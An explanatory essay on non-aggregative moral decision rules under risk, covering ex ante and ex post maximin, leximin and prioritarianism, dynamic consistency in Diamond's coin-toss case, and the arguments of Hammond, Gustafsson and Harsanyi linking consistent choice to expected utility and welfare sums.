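# Non-Aggregative Decision Rules Over Time: Dynamic Consistency and Self-Modification

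## Rules that do not add up people's welfare, and what risk does to them

A moral decision rule ranks the options open to someone whose choice affects other people. Utilitarianism, the most familiar one, chooses the option with the largest total welfare. It is the clearest example of an aggregative rule, which ranks options by a sum, possibly weighted, of people's welfare. Critics object that a total does not show who bears the losses, so enough small gains to many people can outweigh a disaster for one. Non-aggregative rules rank options in some other way. Some give priority to the worst-off person, while others compare one person's claim with another's, so that many small claims cannot together outweigh a large one.

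Philosophers and economists usually introduce these rules with single choices whose results are known. In practice, agents make a series of choices, with chance events in between. Some non-aggregative rules then recommend a plan at the start and later recommend dropping it, even though the plan provided for everything that has happened. Decision theorists have argued for decades over whether this is a fault. They also disagree about whether an agent with such a rule should keep it, bind itself to the plan, or replace the rule. The last option is practical for an artificial agent that can rewrite its own rule.

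Summing welfare over persons is different from taking expected values (probability-weighted averages) of a single score for how things turn out. A rule can do either without the other, and whether it has trouble with plans depends mostly on whether it takes expected values.

### The rules when nothing is uncertain

The philosopher Thomas Nagel described a parent deciding whether to move to a suburb, which would be better for their healthy child, or a city, where their other child could get treatment for a serious medical condition. Derek Parfit later assigned welfare numbers to the case, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) reproduces them. In the suburb, the healthy child has welfare 25 and the sick child 9. In the city, they have 20 and 10. A utilitarian would choose the suburb, because total welfare is 34 there and 30 in the city.

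Maximin picks the option whose worst-off person fares best. Here that is the city, since 10 is more than 9. Nobody else's welfare counts. Leximin starts the same way but breaks ties by the second worst-off person, then the third, and so on.

Prioritarianism also gives extra weight to the badly off, but it is additive, so it serves here as a comparison. It scores an outcome by g(w₁) + … + g(wₙ), where each w is one person's welfare and g is a function that rises more and more slowly, so a unit of welfare adds more to the score when it goes to someone who has little. How far prioritarianism departs from utilitarianism depends on g. If g is the square root, a prioritarian parent still chooses the suburb, which scores 8.00 against the city's 7.63. The parent chooses the city only if g curves more sharply. With g(w) = −1/w, for example, the city scores slightly higher (−0.150 against −0.151).

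Pairwise-claims rules start from what each person stands to gain. The encyclopedia describes legal scholar Matthew Adler's version, in which each person has a claim to whichever outcome leaves them better off. When two people's claims conflict, the outcome with the stronger claim is better. A claim's strength may depend on the size of the gain, how badly off the claimant is, or both. Adler uses this framework to support prioritarianism, which does aggregate. A non-aggregative pairwise-claims rule compares claims one against one even in larger groups, and favors the outcome backed by the strongest single claim.

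Three people and three options are enough to pull the rules apart.

| Option | Ida | Joel | Kim | Sum | Sum of square roots | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 9 | 9 | 20 | 7.41 | 2 |
| B | 9 | 5 | 5 | 19 | 7.47 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 7.35 | 6 |

The utilitarian picks A, and maximin and leximin pick C. Square-root prioritarianism picks B, as does a pairwise-claims rule that measures claims by the size of the gain, though for a different reason. Ida would gain 7 from B over A, while Joel and Kim would each lose 4. Their combined loss of 8 is larger than Ida's gain, but the pairwise rule compares her 7 with each loss of 4 separately, so it prefers B to A. It also prefers B to C, because Ida would gain 3 from B over C, while Joel and Kim would each lose only 1.

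If Joel's number in option C rises from 6 to 7 and the other two stay the same, leximin ranks the new version higher. Maximin ranks the two versions equal because the lowest number is unchanged. It therefore violates even the Pareto principle, under which an option is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Leximin satisfies that principle but still gives absolute priority to the worse off. The encyclopedia illustrates this with a group of people who all have a serious chronic illness, one of whom also gets tension headaches. A pill can either stop his headaches from getting slightly worse or cure everybody else. Leximin requires using the pill for his headaches, however large the group is.

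### Averaging first or judging first

When an option's results are uncertain, a rule can average over the possible outcomes either before or after scoring how welfare is distributed. Here u is the list of everyone's welfare, W is the function that scores such a list, and E is the expected value. An ex ante rule calculates each person's expected welfare and then scores the list of those expectations, W(E[u]). An ex post rule scores everyone's welfare in each possible outcome and then averages the scores, E[W(u)].

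The label "ex post" can be misleading because it sounds like hindsight. Adler and Sanchirico (2006) point out in *Inequality and Uncertainty* that ex ante and ex post rules both apply at the moment of choice and use the same probabilities. They suggest that "expected individual well-being" and "expected social welfare" would be better names, but keep the standard ones.

In their small example, the two orders lead to different choices. A policy leads to one of two equally likely states. In one, Jim has welfare 4 and June has 0; in the other, Jim has 9 and June has 4. The alternative gives each of them 3.7 for certain. W is the sum of the square roots of their welfare levels. Ex post, the two states score 2 and 5, so the policy averages 3.5. Ex ante, Jim expects 6.5 and June expects 2, so the policy scores 3.96. The alternative scores 3.85 under both orders. The ex ante planner therefore chooses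 the policy and the ex post planner rejects it, although both use the same W and the same facts.

If maximin replaces the square roots, the disagreement disappears. June is worst off in both states. Ex ante maximin uses her expected welfare, which is 2, and ex post maximin averages the lowest values in the two states, 0 and 4, which also gives 2. In general, the two rules give different numbers only when chance determines who is worst off.

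The order of operations never matters for a plain sum. Adler and Sanchirico show that utilitarianism is the only rule with this property among those that treat everyone alike and count any gain as a gain. Anyone who wants a rule more concerned with equality therefore has to choose an order, and economists disagree about which. In *Assessing risky social situations* (2009), Fleurbaey names Peter Diamond, Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal among the advocates of the ex ante approach, and Adler and Sanchirico among those of the ex post approach.

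His own objection to ex ante egalitarianism uses a climate example. Suppose a coming change in the climate will either help the extreme latitudes and hurt the low ones or do the reverse, and that both scenarios leave welfare far more unequally spread than no change would. Before anyone knows which scenario is real, nobody's expected welfare has fallen, so an ex ante rule judges the change harmless. This verdict is odd because the planner can already work out that, whichever scenario proves real, the same rule will then judge the result a catastrophe.

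### One dose, two patients

The standard example of the difference is older and much smaller. The economist Peter Diamond (1967) used it in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* against John Harsanyi's argument that rational social choice must be utilitarian. In a hospital version, a doctor has one dose of a drug and two patients, Ann and Bob, with equal need and equal claim. Whoever gets the dose has welfare 1 and the other has 0. The doctor can give it to Ann, give it to Bob, or toss a fair coin to decide.

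Under ex ante maximin, giving Ann the drug outright scores 0, because Bob's expected welfare is the lowest and it is 0. Tossing the coin scores 0.5, because it gives each patient an expected welfare of 0.5. Diamond also thought the toss strictly better, because it gives the second person "a fair shake" (quoted in Adler and Sanchirico). Under ex post maximin, every option scores 0, because one patient always goes without the drug and so the lowest welfare is 0 in every outcome. Fleurbaey notes that any ex post egalitarian rule will be indifferent here, as utilitarianism is, because the final pattern is always one treated patient and one untreated.

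Suppose Ann wins the toss, but the doctor has not yet given out the drug. If the doctor applies the same rule again, the scores are as follows.

| Moment | Option | Expected welfare (Ann, Bob) | Ex ante maximin | Ex post maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | Dose to Ann | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Before the toss | Toss the coin | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After Ann has won | Dose to Ann | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
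| After Ann has won | Toss again | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Under ex ante maximin, the doctor should toss again after each toss, for the same reason each time. The philosopher John Broome raised this objection in the 1980s. Following him, Adler and Sanchirico ask what theory of fair procedure could make two tosses fairer than one. They conclude that Diamond's appeal to fairness, if it is sound, concerns how the dose was allotted, and that welfare numbers leave this out, in whatever order one averages them. A defender of the coin can accept that conclusion and try to add the missing information. The objection shows that expected welfare, recalculated after every event, is a poor record of who has already had a fair chance, but it does not show that Diamond's judgement about the first toss is wrong, and that judgement is hard to give up.

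Bradley and Stefánsson's *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* defines the terms needed to describe exactly what goes wrong. A decision tree is a diagram of a problem that unfolds over time. Square nodes mark the points where the agent chooses, round nodes mark the points where chance determines what happens, and lines lead from each node to what may follow. A plan specifies in advance one line out of every square node, so it covers every choice the agent could face. For example, "Toss, then give the dose to the winner" is a plan. An agent is dynamically consistent if, at each later choice, it carries out the plan it judged best at the start.

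Changing course on new information does not necessarily violate this requirement. Someone who plans to take an umbrella if it rains, and leaves it at home on a dry morning, has followed the plan. In Adler and Sanchirico's version of the example, a person is inconsistent if they plan to take an umbrella if it rains but wear a poncho instead when it does, even though their tastes haven't changed and they fully foresaw the rain.

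The argument that the doctor is inconsistent rests on two more assumptions. Reduction means judging a plan exactly as one would judge a single gamble with the same outcomes and probabilities. It lets the doctor score "toss, then honour the result" at 0.5 without considering the order of events. Forward-looking choice means choosing only by what can still happen. The economist Peter Hammond, who built a theorem on it, calls this consequentialism, though it is not the ethical doctrine of that name. If the doctor may toss as often as she likes, the decision tree ahead of her after the first toss is an exact copy of the one she started with. A forward-looking chooser has to do the same thing in both, so if she tossed at the start, she must toss again.

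One could object that if tosses use up no welfare, she has done nothing wrong by tossing again, because the plan "toss twice and honour the second result" also scored 0.5 at the start. Adler and Sanchirico answer this objection with an example in which a planner has 100 units of welfare to allot by coin, and every toss after the first uses up one unit. Under ex ante maximin, honouring the first toss scores 50 at the outset and tossing twice scores 49.5, so the plan to stop after one toss is strictly better. Once the coin lands, however, honouring it scores 0, while another toss still scores 49.5. A planner who re-decides in this way keeps tossing until a single unit is left. Adler and Sanchirico show that the same problem arises under a less extreme rule, total welfare minus half the gap between the two people, where their ex ante planner keeps tossing until two units remain.

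### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

A small change to the hospital case gives a sharper conflict without repeated tossing. Suppose that if Bob misses the dose, an older drug would do him a little good, worth 0.1. The older drug would do nothing for Ann. There is time for only one toss, and after it the doctor must treat somebody.

Giving Ann the dose now yields welfare of 1 for her and 0.1 for Bob, so its ex ante maximin score is 0.1. Giving it to Bob yields 0 for Ann and 1 for him, for a score of 0. Tossing the coin and following it gives Ann an expected welfare of 0.5 and Bob 0.55. This plan scores 0.5, so it is the best of the three. If the coin then comes up for Bob, following it scores 0, while giving the dose to Ann scores 0.1.

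What the doctor does next depends on what kind of chooser she is. A naive chooser, which Bradley and Stefánsson call "myopic", decides afresh at each step. She tosses the coin intending to follow the result, and so believes that Bob has an even chance of getting the dose. But she then gives it to Ann whoever wins, so Bob never had that chance.

A sophisticated chooser predicts her later choices and plans around them. She sees that she will give Ann the dose however the coin lands, so for her the toss is worth 0.1, no more than giving Ann the dose at once. If tossing takes any effort, she skips it. She always carries out the plans she makes, but she can't choose the plan she ranks highest, which is to toss the coin and follow it, worth 0.5. She would therefore welcome a way to bind herself to that plan, such as a colleague with orders to follow the coin. Adler and Sanchirico describe an ex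 ante planner in the same position, who binds herself at the start and regrets it as soon as the uncertainty is resolved.

A resolute chooser sticks to the plan the rule recommended at the start. If Bob wins the toss, she gives him the dose, even though the rule, applied again at that point, scores this 0 and the alternative 0.1. She gives up forward-looking choice, because what she does at the second node depends on a toss that is already over.

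According to Bradley and Stefánsson, most decision theorists think that rationality requires sophistication, which means reasoning backwards from the last choice to the first. People who settle things by coin toss seem much more resolute than that, since they do hand over the prize after the coin has landed. In a well-known example from the economist Mark Machina, a mother will not toss a second time for the losing child, and the example is persuasive because she seems so sensible.

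A doctor who follows ex post maximin acts the same way whether she is naive, sophisticated or resolute. She scores giving the dose to Ann at 0.1, giving it to Bob at 0, and tossing a coin at 0.05, the average of the two. So she gives the dose to Ann, and she would do the same even if someone else had already tossed the coin.

### Independence, and which rules satisfy it

A single axiom, independence, explains why the two doctors behave differently. It requires that mixing two options with the same third option, at the same probability, never changes which of the two is preferred. In symbols, for options p, q and r and any probability α above zero, p is better than q exactly when αp + (1 − α)r is better than αq + (1 − α)r. Much of the literature on fairness instead uses the sure-thing principle, a closely related principle that economists often state without given probabilities. Bradley and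 Stefánsson treat the two as nearly the same.

The hospital case with the older drug breaks Independence in one step. Let p be the dose to Ann, which scores 0.1, and q the dose to Bob, which scores 0, so p is better than q. Now suppose each is mixed with p at probability one half. Mixing p with p leaves p, which still scores 0.1, while mixing q with p gives the coin toss, which scores 0.5. The order has reversed, although both options were mixed with the same thing in the same proportion. In Diamond's original version, p and q tie, but the same mixing makes the toss strictly better than p.

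Ex post rules cannot reverse the ranking of two options when each is mixed in the same proportion with the same third option. If V(p) is the expected value of W under option p, then V(αp + (1 − α)r) = αV(p) + (1 − α)V(r), because an expected value is a probability-weighted average. Subtracting the matching expression for q cancels the r terms and leaves α(V(p) − V(q)), which has the same sign as V(p) − V(q). The proof holds for any W that turns a distribution of welfare into a number, including a sum or a minimum. The cancelling also explains why the ex post doctor keeps to her plan. Each branch of the tree adds a separate amount to the plan's value, so the best plan already contains the best choice on every branch, and she has no reason to revise it when she reaches one.

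An ex post rule that takes expected values therefore satisfies Independence, whether or not it adds up people's welfare. Maximin is dynamically inconsistent only in its ex ante version. Adding up welfare does not guarantee dynamic consistency. Ex ante prioritarianism adds up welfare, and with square roots it scores the dose to Ann at 1 and the toss at 1.41. It gives the same two scores after the toss, so a naive prioritarian of this kind keeps tossing, just as the ex ante maximin doctor does.

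Consistency has drawbacks. According to the encyclopedia, ex post prioritarianism has the form of expected utility but can reject an option that gives everyone higher expected welfare. Ex ante prioritarianism never rejects such an option, but it does not have the form of expected utility. The hospital case shows a more immediate drawback, which is that the ex post doctor has no reason to toss the coin at all.

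In decision theory, "maximin" often means a different rule, which is to choose the act whose worst possible result is best, whatever the probabilities. This rule concerns the worst state of the world, while the moral rule concerns the worst-off person. The decision-theory rule does violate Independence. It ranks a sure 2 above a sure 1, but if each is mixed with the same chance of getting 0, both have the same worst case, so it ranks them equally.

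Leximin also needs separate handling because, as Adler and Sanchirico point out, no numerical score reproduces its ranking, so there is nothing to take the expected value of. A natural substitute compares options by the expected welfare of whoever ends up lowest, breaks ties by the expected welfare of whoever ends up second lowest, and continues upwards. Mixing both options with the same third option in the same proportion doesn't change any of these comparisons, so Independence holds. The rule still falls short of expected utility in the strict sense because it lacks continuity. Even the smallest difference in expected welfare at the lowest position outweighs any difference higher up.

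Pairwise-claims rules differ in whether they satisfy Independence. If a rule compares only people's expected gains, mixing two options with the same third option shrinks every gain in the same proportion, so the strongest claim stays strongest and Independence holds for any pair. But such a rule may fail to produce a ranking. Suppose the possible distributions for three people are (5, 5, 5), (8, 3, 3) and (6, 6, 1). Judged by the largest single gain, the second beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third. If lower expected welfare also strengthens a person's claim, the rule violates Independence. Ann and Bob then have equal claims to the dose, but Bob, who expects 0 without a toss, has a stronger claim to a toss than Ann has to avoid one.

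| Rule under risk | Adds over persons? | Takes expected values of a score for final distributions? | Satisfies Independence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ex post prioritarianism | Yes, after transforming welfare | Yes | Yes |
| Ex ante prioritarianism | Yes, after transforming expected welfare | No | No |
| Ex post maximin | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ex ante maximin | No | No | No |
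| Ex post leximin | No | Yes, one position at a time | Yes |
| Ex ante leximin | No | No | No |
| Pairwise claims, expected gains only | No | No | Yes for each pair, but the ranking can cycle |
| Pairwise claims, expected gains and levels | No | No | No |

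## The case that consistent choice requires expected utility

The ex ante rules in the table above all violate Independence, and many economists and philosophers take that as sufficient reason to reject them. Because the rules' defenders deny the axiom, these critics argue from what happens to an agent who makes choices in sequence. The most general version of this argument comes from the economist Peter Hammond. He says in Mongin's *Interview of Peter J. Hammond* (2019) that he thought of it in 1980, when he saw that adding chance events to his earlier result about sequences of choices would yield Independence.

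### Hammond's argument from decision trees

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, does not begin by assuming that an agent has preferences. He begins with a behaviour norm, which lists the acceptable moves at every choice node of a decision tree. At least one move must be acceptable at each node, since doing nothing is also a move. Every path through the tree ends in a consequence, which includes anything of ethical importance that happened along the way. Hammond places three conditions on the norm:

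- **Unrestricted domain.** The norm covers every finite decision tree that one could build from the consequences.
- **Consistency.** The acceptable moves at a node are the same whether the node lies deep inside a tree or a new tree starts there.
- **Consequentialism.** The results an agent may end up with depend only on which results are available, and the layout of the tree makes no difference.

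Hammond tells Mongin that consistency is close to a tautology, because an agent's earlier plans are irrelevant once it reaches a node. He says the consequentialist condition does "by far the most work". Together, the two conditions make choice forward-looking and require the agent to carry out the plan it would have picked if it could have fixed everything at the start.

The argument first shows that the norm must follow a ranking. Consider the pairwise-claims rule whose preferences form a cycle. It prefers (8, 3, 3) to (5, 5, 5), (6, 6, 1) to (8, 3, 3), and (5, 5, 5) to (6, 6, 1). An agent offered all three at once must find at least one acceptable. Suppose it is (5, 5, 5). Now let the agent either take (6, 6, 1) immediately or move on to a choice between (5, 5, 5) and (8, 3, 3). The same three results are available, so by consequentialism (5, 5, 5) must be acceptable here too. But the agent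 can only get it by choosing it over (8, 3, 3) at the second node. Consistency requires the agent to choose there as if those were the only two options from the start, and in that choice the rule favors (8, 3, 3). The same problem arises whichever option we start with, because each loses to one of the others. Hammond proves that a norm meeting his conditions must follow a complete and transitive ordering, which means that it can compare any two options and its preferences never form a cycle.

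Adding a chance node then gives Independence. Suppose the agent chooses p over q when those are the only two options. In a larger tree, the agent gets to make this choice with probability α and otherwise receives r.

1. By consistency, an agent who reaches the choice takes p, exactly as it would if the tree had started there.
2. Seen from the start, its behaviour therefore produces the gamble αp + (1 − α)r.
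3. The only other gamble available at the start was αq + (1 − α)r. By consequentialism, an agent offered these two gambles in a single, irrevocable choice must also take the one with p.

The doctor with the older drug can't satisfy both consequentialism and consistency. If she chooses after the toss, she treats Ann however the coin lands, but she accepts an irrevocable toss if offered one. If she is sophisticated, she violates consequentialism, since her results depend on when she chooses as well as on what is available. If she is resolute, she violates consistency, because she gives Bob the dose when he wins the toss but would have given it to Ann without a toss.

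Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, restates the practical complaint from his short note *Consistent Plans, Consequentialism, and Expected Utility* (1989) that the main alternatives to expected utility leave an agent at risk of revising its plans even though nothing unforeseen has happened. In the interview, he gives two more reasons for applying the consistency condition to later nodes. First, if a node inside a tree may be treated differently from the same node at the start of a tree, this should also be allowed when nothing is uncertain. The argument for having an ordering then fails, although his main opponents assume an ordering themselves. Second, if later nodes were exempt, an agent would have to know what came before every choice it faces, including any resolutions it once made.

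*Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond 2022) bases a later version of the argument on regret. It uses an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, who discovered that his own preferences violated Independence. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to order it with a radio for $2,228.41 in total, because the difference seems small. Then he realises that if he already owned the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio. Ordering the radio would be a mistake he could have predicted, unlike the bad luck of losing a sensible bet. Hammond proves that an agent can avoid predictable mistakes in every finite decision tree only if its preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy Independence and a version of the sure-thing principle.

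### Why continuity is a separate condition

This does not yet give expected utility, so Hammond adds continuity, which requires that small enough changes in probability never reverse a strict preference. If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X with a small enough chance of Z must still be better than Y.

Ex post leximin satisfies Hammond's other conditions but violates continuity. For two people, let X be (5, 9), Y be (5, 8) and Z be (4, 20). Leximin ranks X above Y and Y above Z. Now replace X with a gamble that gives Z with a probability of one in a million and X otherwise. The expected lowest level is now just below 5, so leximin ranks Y above the gamble. The same is true for any positive probability of Z, however small.

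An agent with this rule never has to abandon a plan, so the argument from sequences of choices gives it no reason to change. The objection that it is absurd to let a one-in-a-million risk of a small loss at the bottom outweigh everything else applies equally to a single choice. Hammond (2022) recognises that continuity excludes rules of this kind and remarks that they seem relevant to philosophical work on competing claims.

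### Paying twice to end up where one began

Decision theorists often make the case against violating Independence more concrete by adding money. Suppose the doctor with the older drug has already filed an order to treat Ann. She can change the order at any time, but each change costs the ward money and leaves both patients worse off by 0.02. If the doctor follows ex ante maximin naively, she pays as follows.

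| Moment | Leave the order unchanged | Pay to change it | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | Treat Ann: 0.10 | Follow the coin: 0.48 | Pays |
| After Bob has won | Treat Bob: −0.02 | Treat Ann: 0.06 | Pays again |
| After Ann has won | Treat Ann: 0.08 | Treat Bob: −0.04 | Leaves it |

If Bob wins, the doctor has paid twice to return to the order she started with. Ann ends up with 0.96 and Bob with 0.06, instead of the 1 and 0.1 they would have had if she had done nothing. If Ann wins, the doctor has paid once for the same treatment. Both patients are worse off however the coin lands. The fees could be much larger, since she would pay any fee below 0.4 before the toss and any fee below 0.1 after Bob wins.

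A sophisticated doctor avoids this loss because she foresees the second payment. However, *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* (Gustafsson 2020) describes how such a chooser can still lose money. She predicts that she will treat Ann whatever happens, so she pays a fee for an arrangement that forces her to follow the coin. This gives Ann an expectation of 0.48 and Bob 0.53. If she had tossed the coin and followed it without paying the fee, their expectations would have been 0.5 and 0.55.

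Paying once for a binding arrangement is a weaker sign of irrationality than paying twice for nothing. The doctor gets the toss she wanted, and sensible people also pay for locks. Hammond's theorem doesn't depend on anyone charging a fee. He was dissatisfied with the similar money-pump argument against circular preferences, because it usually ignores that people become less willing to pay as they grow poorer.

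### What Gustafsson's argument assumes

Gustafsson's main argument doesn't depend on fees either. He asks how little one has to assume to show that violating Independence is irrational, and the answer depends on the version of Independence.

The weakest version forbids only the pattern of preferring A to B while also preferring B mixed with C to A mixed with C in the same proportion. Gustafsson argues against this pattern using a decision tree with one chance node and one choice node. At the chance node, the agent either receives C or goes on to choose between A and B. If the agent would choose A, then at the start it is following a plan it likes less than the plan to choose B. If it would choose B, it acts against its preference for A at the choice node.

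Two assumptions turn this into a proof of irrationality. Under the first, which Gustafsson calls the Principle of Prospect Guidance, an agent should not follow a plan if another available plan offers a gamble the agent prefers. A plan is available if the agent can follow it intentionally. Under the second, the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, there is no possible situation in which rational preferences force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality.

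The doctor with the older drug has the forbidden pattern of preferences. She prefers treating Ann to treating Bob, but prefers an even chance of treating either to treating Ann for certain. So the argument against ex ante maximin needs only these two assumptions. Diamond's original case, in which the two treatments tie, doesn't fit this pattern and needs a different decision tree.

Expected utility also requires more than the weakest version. Gustafsson proves this with a deliberately implausible theory that has good, neutral and "cancelling" outcomes. An option's value is its chance of a good outcome minus its chance of a cancelling one, or zero if the result is negative. A good outcome is better than a neutral one, but if each is mixed half and half with a cancelling outcome, both gambles are worth zero. This theory never reverses a preference, as the doctor does, but it isn't expected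 utility because mixing can erase a preference. To rule it out, Gustafsson adds these assumptions:

- The agent can compare any two options.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- If it prefers X to Y, it still prefers X after every outcome in X has become very slightly worse.
- It prefers X to Y if every outcome in X is at least as good as an equally probable outcome in Y, and one is better.

He concedes that arguments of this kind don't seem able to establish that an agent must be able to compare everything.

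The best-known objection to Independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Together these preferences violate Independence, so if both are rational, Independence can't be a requirement of rationality.

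Gustafsson replies with another tree. Suppose a fair coin decides which of the two choices the person will face, and they would pay a dollar to get their preferred option in either one. Before the fee, always taking the preferred option gives a 50% chance of $1 million, a 5% chance of $5 million and a 45% chance of nothing. Always taking the other option gives the same chances, so the person plans to pay a dollar that doesn't improve their chances. This reply doesn't require that they can compare every pair of options or that their preferences are transitive, and it relies on a dominance principle that Lara Buchak, a philosopher who defends the Allais preferences, accepts.

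The same kind of tree can be used against the preferences in Diamond's original case, where the doctor prefers a toss to treating Ann for certain and to treating Bob for certain. Suppose a first coin decides which of those two treatments she can choose instead of a toss, and she would pay a small fee for the toss either way. Always paying gives each patient an even chance of the dose, but so does never paying, because the first coin then decides who gets it. Besides his original two assumptions, Gustafsson needs only to assume here that a preference survives a very slight worsening of the preferred option, and that one gamble is better than another if each of its outcomes is better than an equally probable outcome of the other.

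Most of the remaining disagreement is about the word "available". A sophisticated doctor who knows that she will treat Ann might deny that she can choose the plan of following the coin. Gustafsson replies that her own decision rule is the only reason she won't follow that plan, and that rule is what the argument is meant to assess. This reply is convincing if the question is whether she should have such a rule, but it is less helpful to a doctor who already has the rule and can't change it before the coin lands.

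### A series of choices that makes everyone expect less

People often favor ex ante rules because these rules satisfy ex ante Pareto, the principle that an option is better if it gives everyone a higher expectation. Gustafsson (2021) argues in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto* that this advantage disappears when choices are made in sequence.

Gustafsson's example involves two people, Alice and Bob, and a fair coin. After the toss, an agent chooses between an equal distribution and an unequal one with a slightly larger total. The unequal distribution favors Alice if the coin lands heads and Bob if it lands tails. He shows that the problem arises for every prioritarian function, but the square root gives convenient numbers. Let the equal distribution give 4 to each person, and the unequal one 9 to the person favored by the coin and 0 to the other.

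Once the coin has landed, no uncertainty remains. The equal distribution scores 2 + 2 = 4, and the unequal one scores 3 + 0 = 3. An ex ante prioritarian therefore chooses the equal distribution whether the coin landed heads or tails. Before the toss, the four possible plans look like this.

| Plan | Alice's expectation | Bob's expectation | Ex ante prioritarian score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal after heads and tails | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
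| Equal after heads, unequal after tails | 2 | 6.5 | 3.96 |
| Unequal after heads, equal after tails | 6.5 | 2 | 3.96 |
| Unequal after heads and tails | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.24 |

The agent always chooses equality, which gives each person an expectation of 4. Each would have expected 4.5 if it had always chosen the unequal distribution, which is the plan its own rule ranks highest at the start. Being sophisticated doesn't help the agent, because foreseeing its later choices doesn't change them.

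With the same numbers, ex ante maximin ranks the gamble above equality before the toss (4.5 against 4), but ranks equality higher after it (4 against 0). Ex post maximin ranks equality higher both before and after the toss (4 against 0), so it is consistent, but it also leaves both people with lower expectations than the gamble would. An ex ante rule applied afresh at each step therefore leads to the same choice that its supporters criticised the ex post rule for making, and also reverses its own earlier ranking.

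How much this matters depends on why someone accepts ex ante prioritarianism. It undercuts the argument that the rule protects everybody's expectations, but it has less force against someone who cares mainly about people who are certain to end up badly off, since after the toss one person would get 0. Gustafsson replies that the expectations still count before the toss, when it is already clear that following the rule will lower them for everyone. He concludes that prioritarians can't use ex ante Pareto to choose the ex ante version over the ex post one.

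### From expected utility to a sum over persons

The argument so far does not require adding up people's welfare. In Hammond's theorem, a consequence can be a complete distribution of welfare, and the theorem does not specify how utility depends on the people in it. If the utility of a distribution is the welfare of its worst-off member, an agent who maximises expected utility follows ex post maximin and still satisfies consistency, consequentialism and continuity. Hammond's early work on these trees led him to conclude, in a 1983 paper, that dynamic consistency requires an ex post approach.

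The step to a sum comes from a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2003) explains its main conditions. Each person ranks gambles by expected utility, and so does society. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, society is too (Pareto indifference). Under these conditions, society's utility function is a constant plus a weighted sum of individual utilities.

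Ann and Bob can show why. Let V(a, b) be society's utility when Ann has welfare a and Bob has b, and suppose each of them ranks gambles by expected welfare. A coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives each an expectation of 0.5, as does a certain (0.5, 0.5). Both people are indifferent, so society must be indifferent as well. But society also takes expected values, so the toss is worth the average of V(1, 0) and V(0, 1). Therefore

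V(0.5, 0.5) = ½V(1, 0) + ½V(0, 1).

The same reasoning works for any two distributions and any probability, so V changes at a constant rate along every straight line between distributions. Only functions of the form V(a, b) = k + m·a + n·b, with constants k, m and n, have this property. Ex post maximin breaks Pareto indifference because it gives the sure distribution 0.5 and the toss 0. Ex ante maximin respects Pareto indifference, but it does not take expected values of a score for final distributions.

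Harsanyi's theorem allows some people's utility to count more than others'. Blackorby and colleagues derive equal weights by adding conditions, the most important of which is that it should make no difference who has which utility level. They prove that adding the same list of numbers to two distributions never changes how society ranks them, which leads to a plain sum. For example, adding (−2.5, −1.5) to (3, 1) and (2, 2) gives (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). These contain the same numbers with the people swapped, so they tie, and so do (3, 1) and (2, 2). Any two distributions between two people with the same total tie in this way, so society cannot prefer the more equal one.

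The conclusion is about welfare only if the utility in the theorem measures welfare. Blackorby and colleagues state this as a separate assumption, the Bernoulli hypothesis, which requires each person to value a gamble at the expected value of their own well-being. Without it, a person's utility function might reflect their attitude to risk as well as how well off they are, and the sum in the theorem would not be a sum of welfare. In the interview, Mongin tells Hammond that critics of Harsanyi's interpretation usually find this difficulty more worrying than the problem of setting the weights.

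Hammond's 1992 paper derives a sum of individual utilities, but only by adding conditions about persons to his conditions about decision trees. Under one of these, which he calls individualistic consequentialism, only each person's own chances matter, not how one person's luck is connected with another's. Suppose one coin toss gives Ann and Bob either 1 each or 0 each, and another gives 1 to one of them and 0 to the other. Each person has an even chance of 1 in either toss, so Hammond's condition requires society to be indifferent between them. Ex post maximin values the first toss at 0.5 and the second at 0. The condition therefore rules out an ex post egalitarian's concern for how people end up relative to each other.

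Hammond also defines a person's welfare as whatever function we should maximise in expectation when a decision affects only that person. His sum of welfare is therefore compatible with views other than ordinary utilitarianism. For example, an ex post prioritarian who uses square roots maximises the expected square root of well-being in a one-person case, so on Hammond's definition that square root is the person's welfare, and adding up square roots counts as adding up welfare. Hammond acknowledges that his objective shares only its structure with classical utilitarianism, and that welfare probably means something very different in the two.

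Harsanyi's theorems concern risk, where the probabilities are given, and as Mongin and Pivato (2018) note, they build on the theory of expected utility developed by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Later work shows that one can assume less. Picture a grid with a row for each person and a column for each possible state of the world, where each cell contains what that person gets in that state. Mongin and Pivato proved in an earlier paper, from 2015, that two consistency conditions on such grids do most of the work:

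- If every person finds their own row at least as good in one grid as in another, society ranks that grid at least as high. This is a form of ex ante Pareto.
- If society finds every column at least as good in one grid as in another, it ranks that grid at least as high. A forward-looking agent needs this condition to avoid regretting its plan whatever state it discovers.

The row condition lets us compare what one person gets while ignoring everyone else, and the column condition does the same for a single state. Since every row crosses every column, the two together let us compare outcomes in a single cell while ignoring the rest. Given continuity and a wide enough range of grids, the value of a grid must then be a sum with one term for each cell. If tastes don't depend on the state, each term is a probability multiplied by a person's utility. The conditions therefore lead to both expected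 utility and addition over persons, though neither is stated in terms of expected values.

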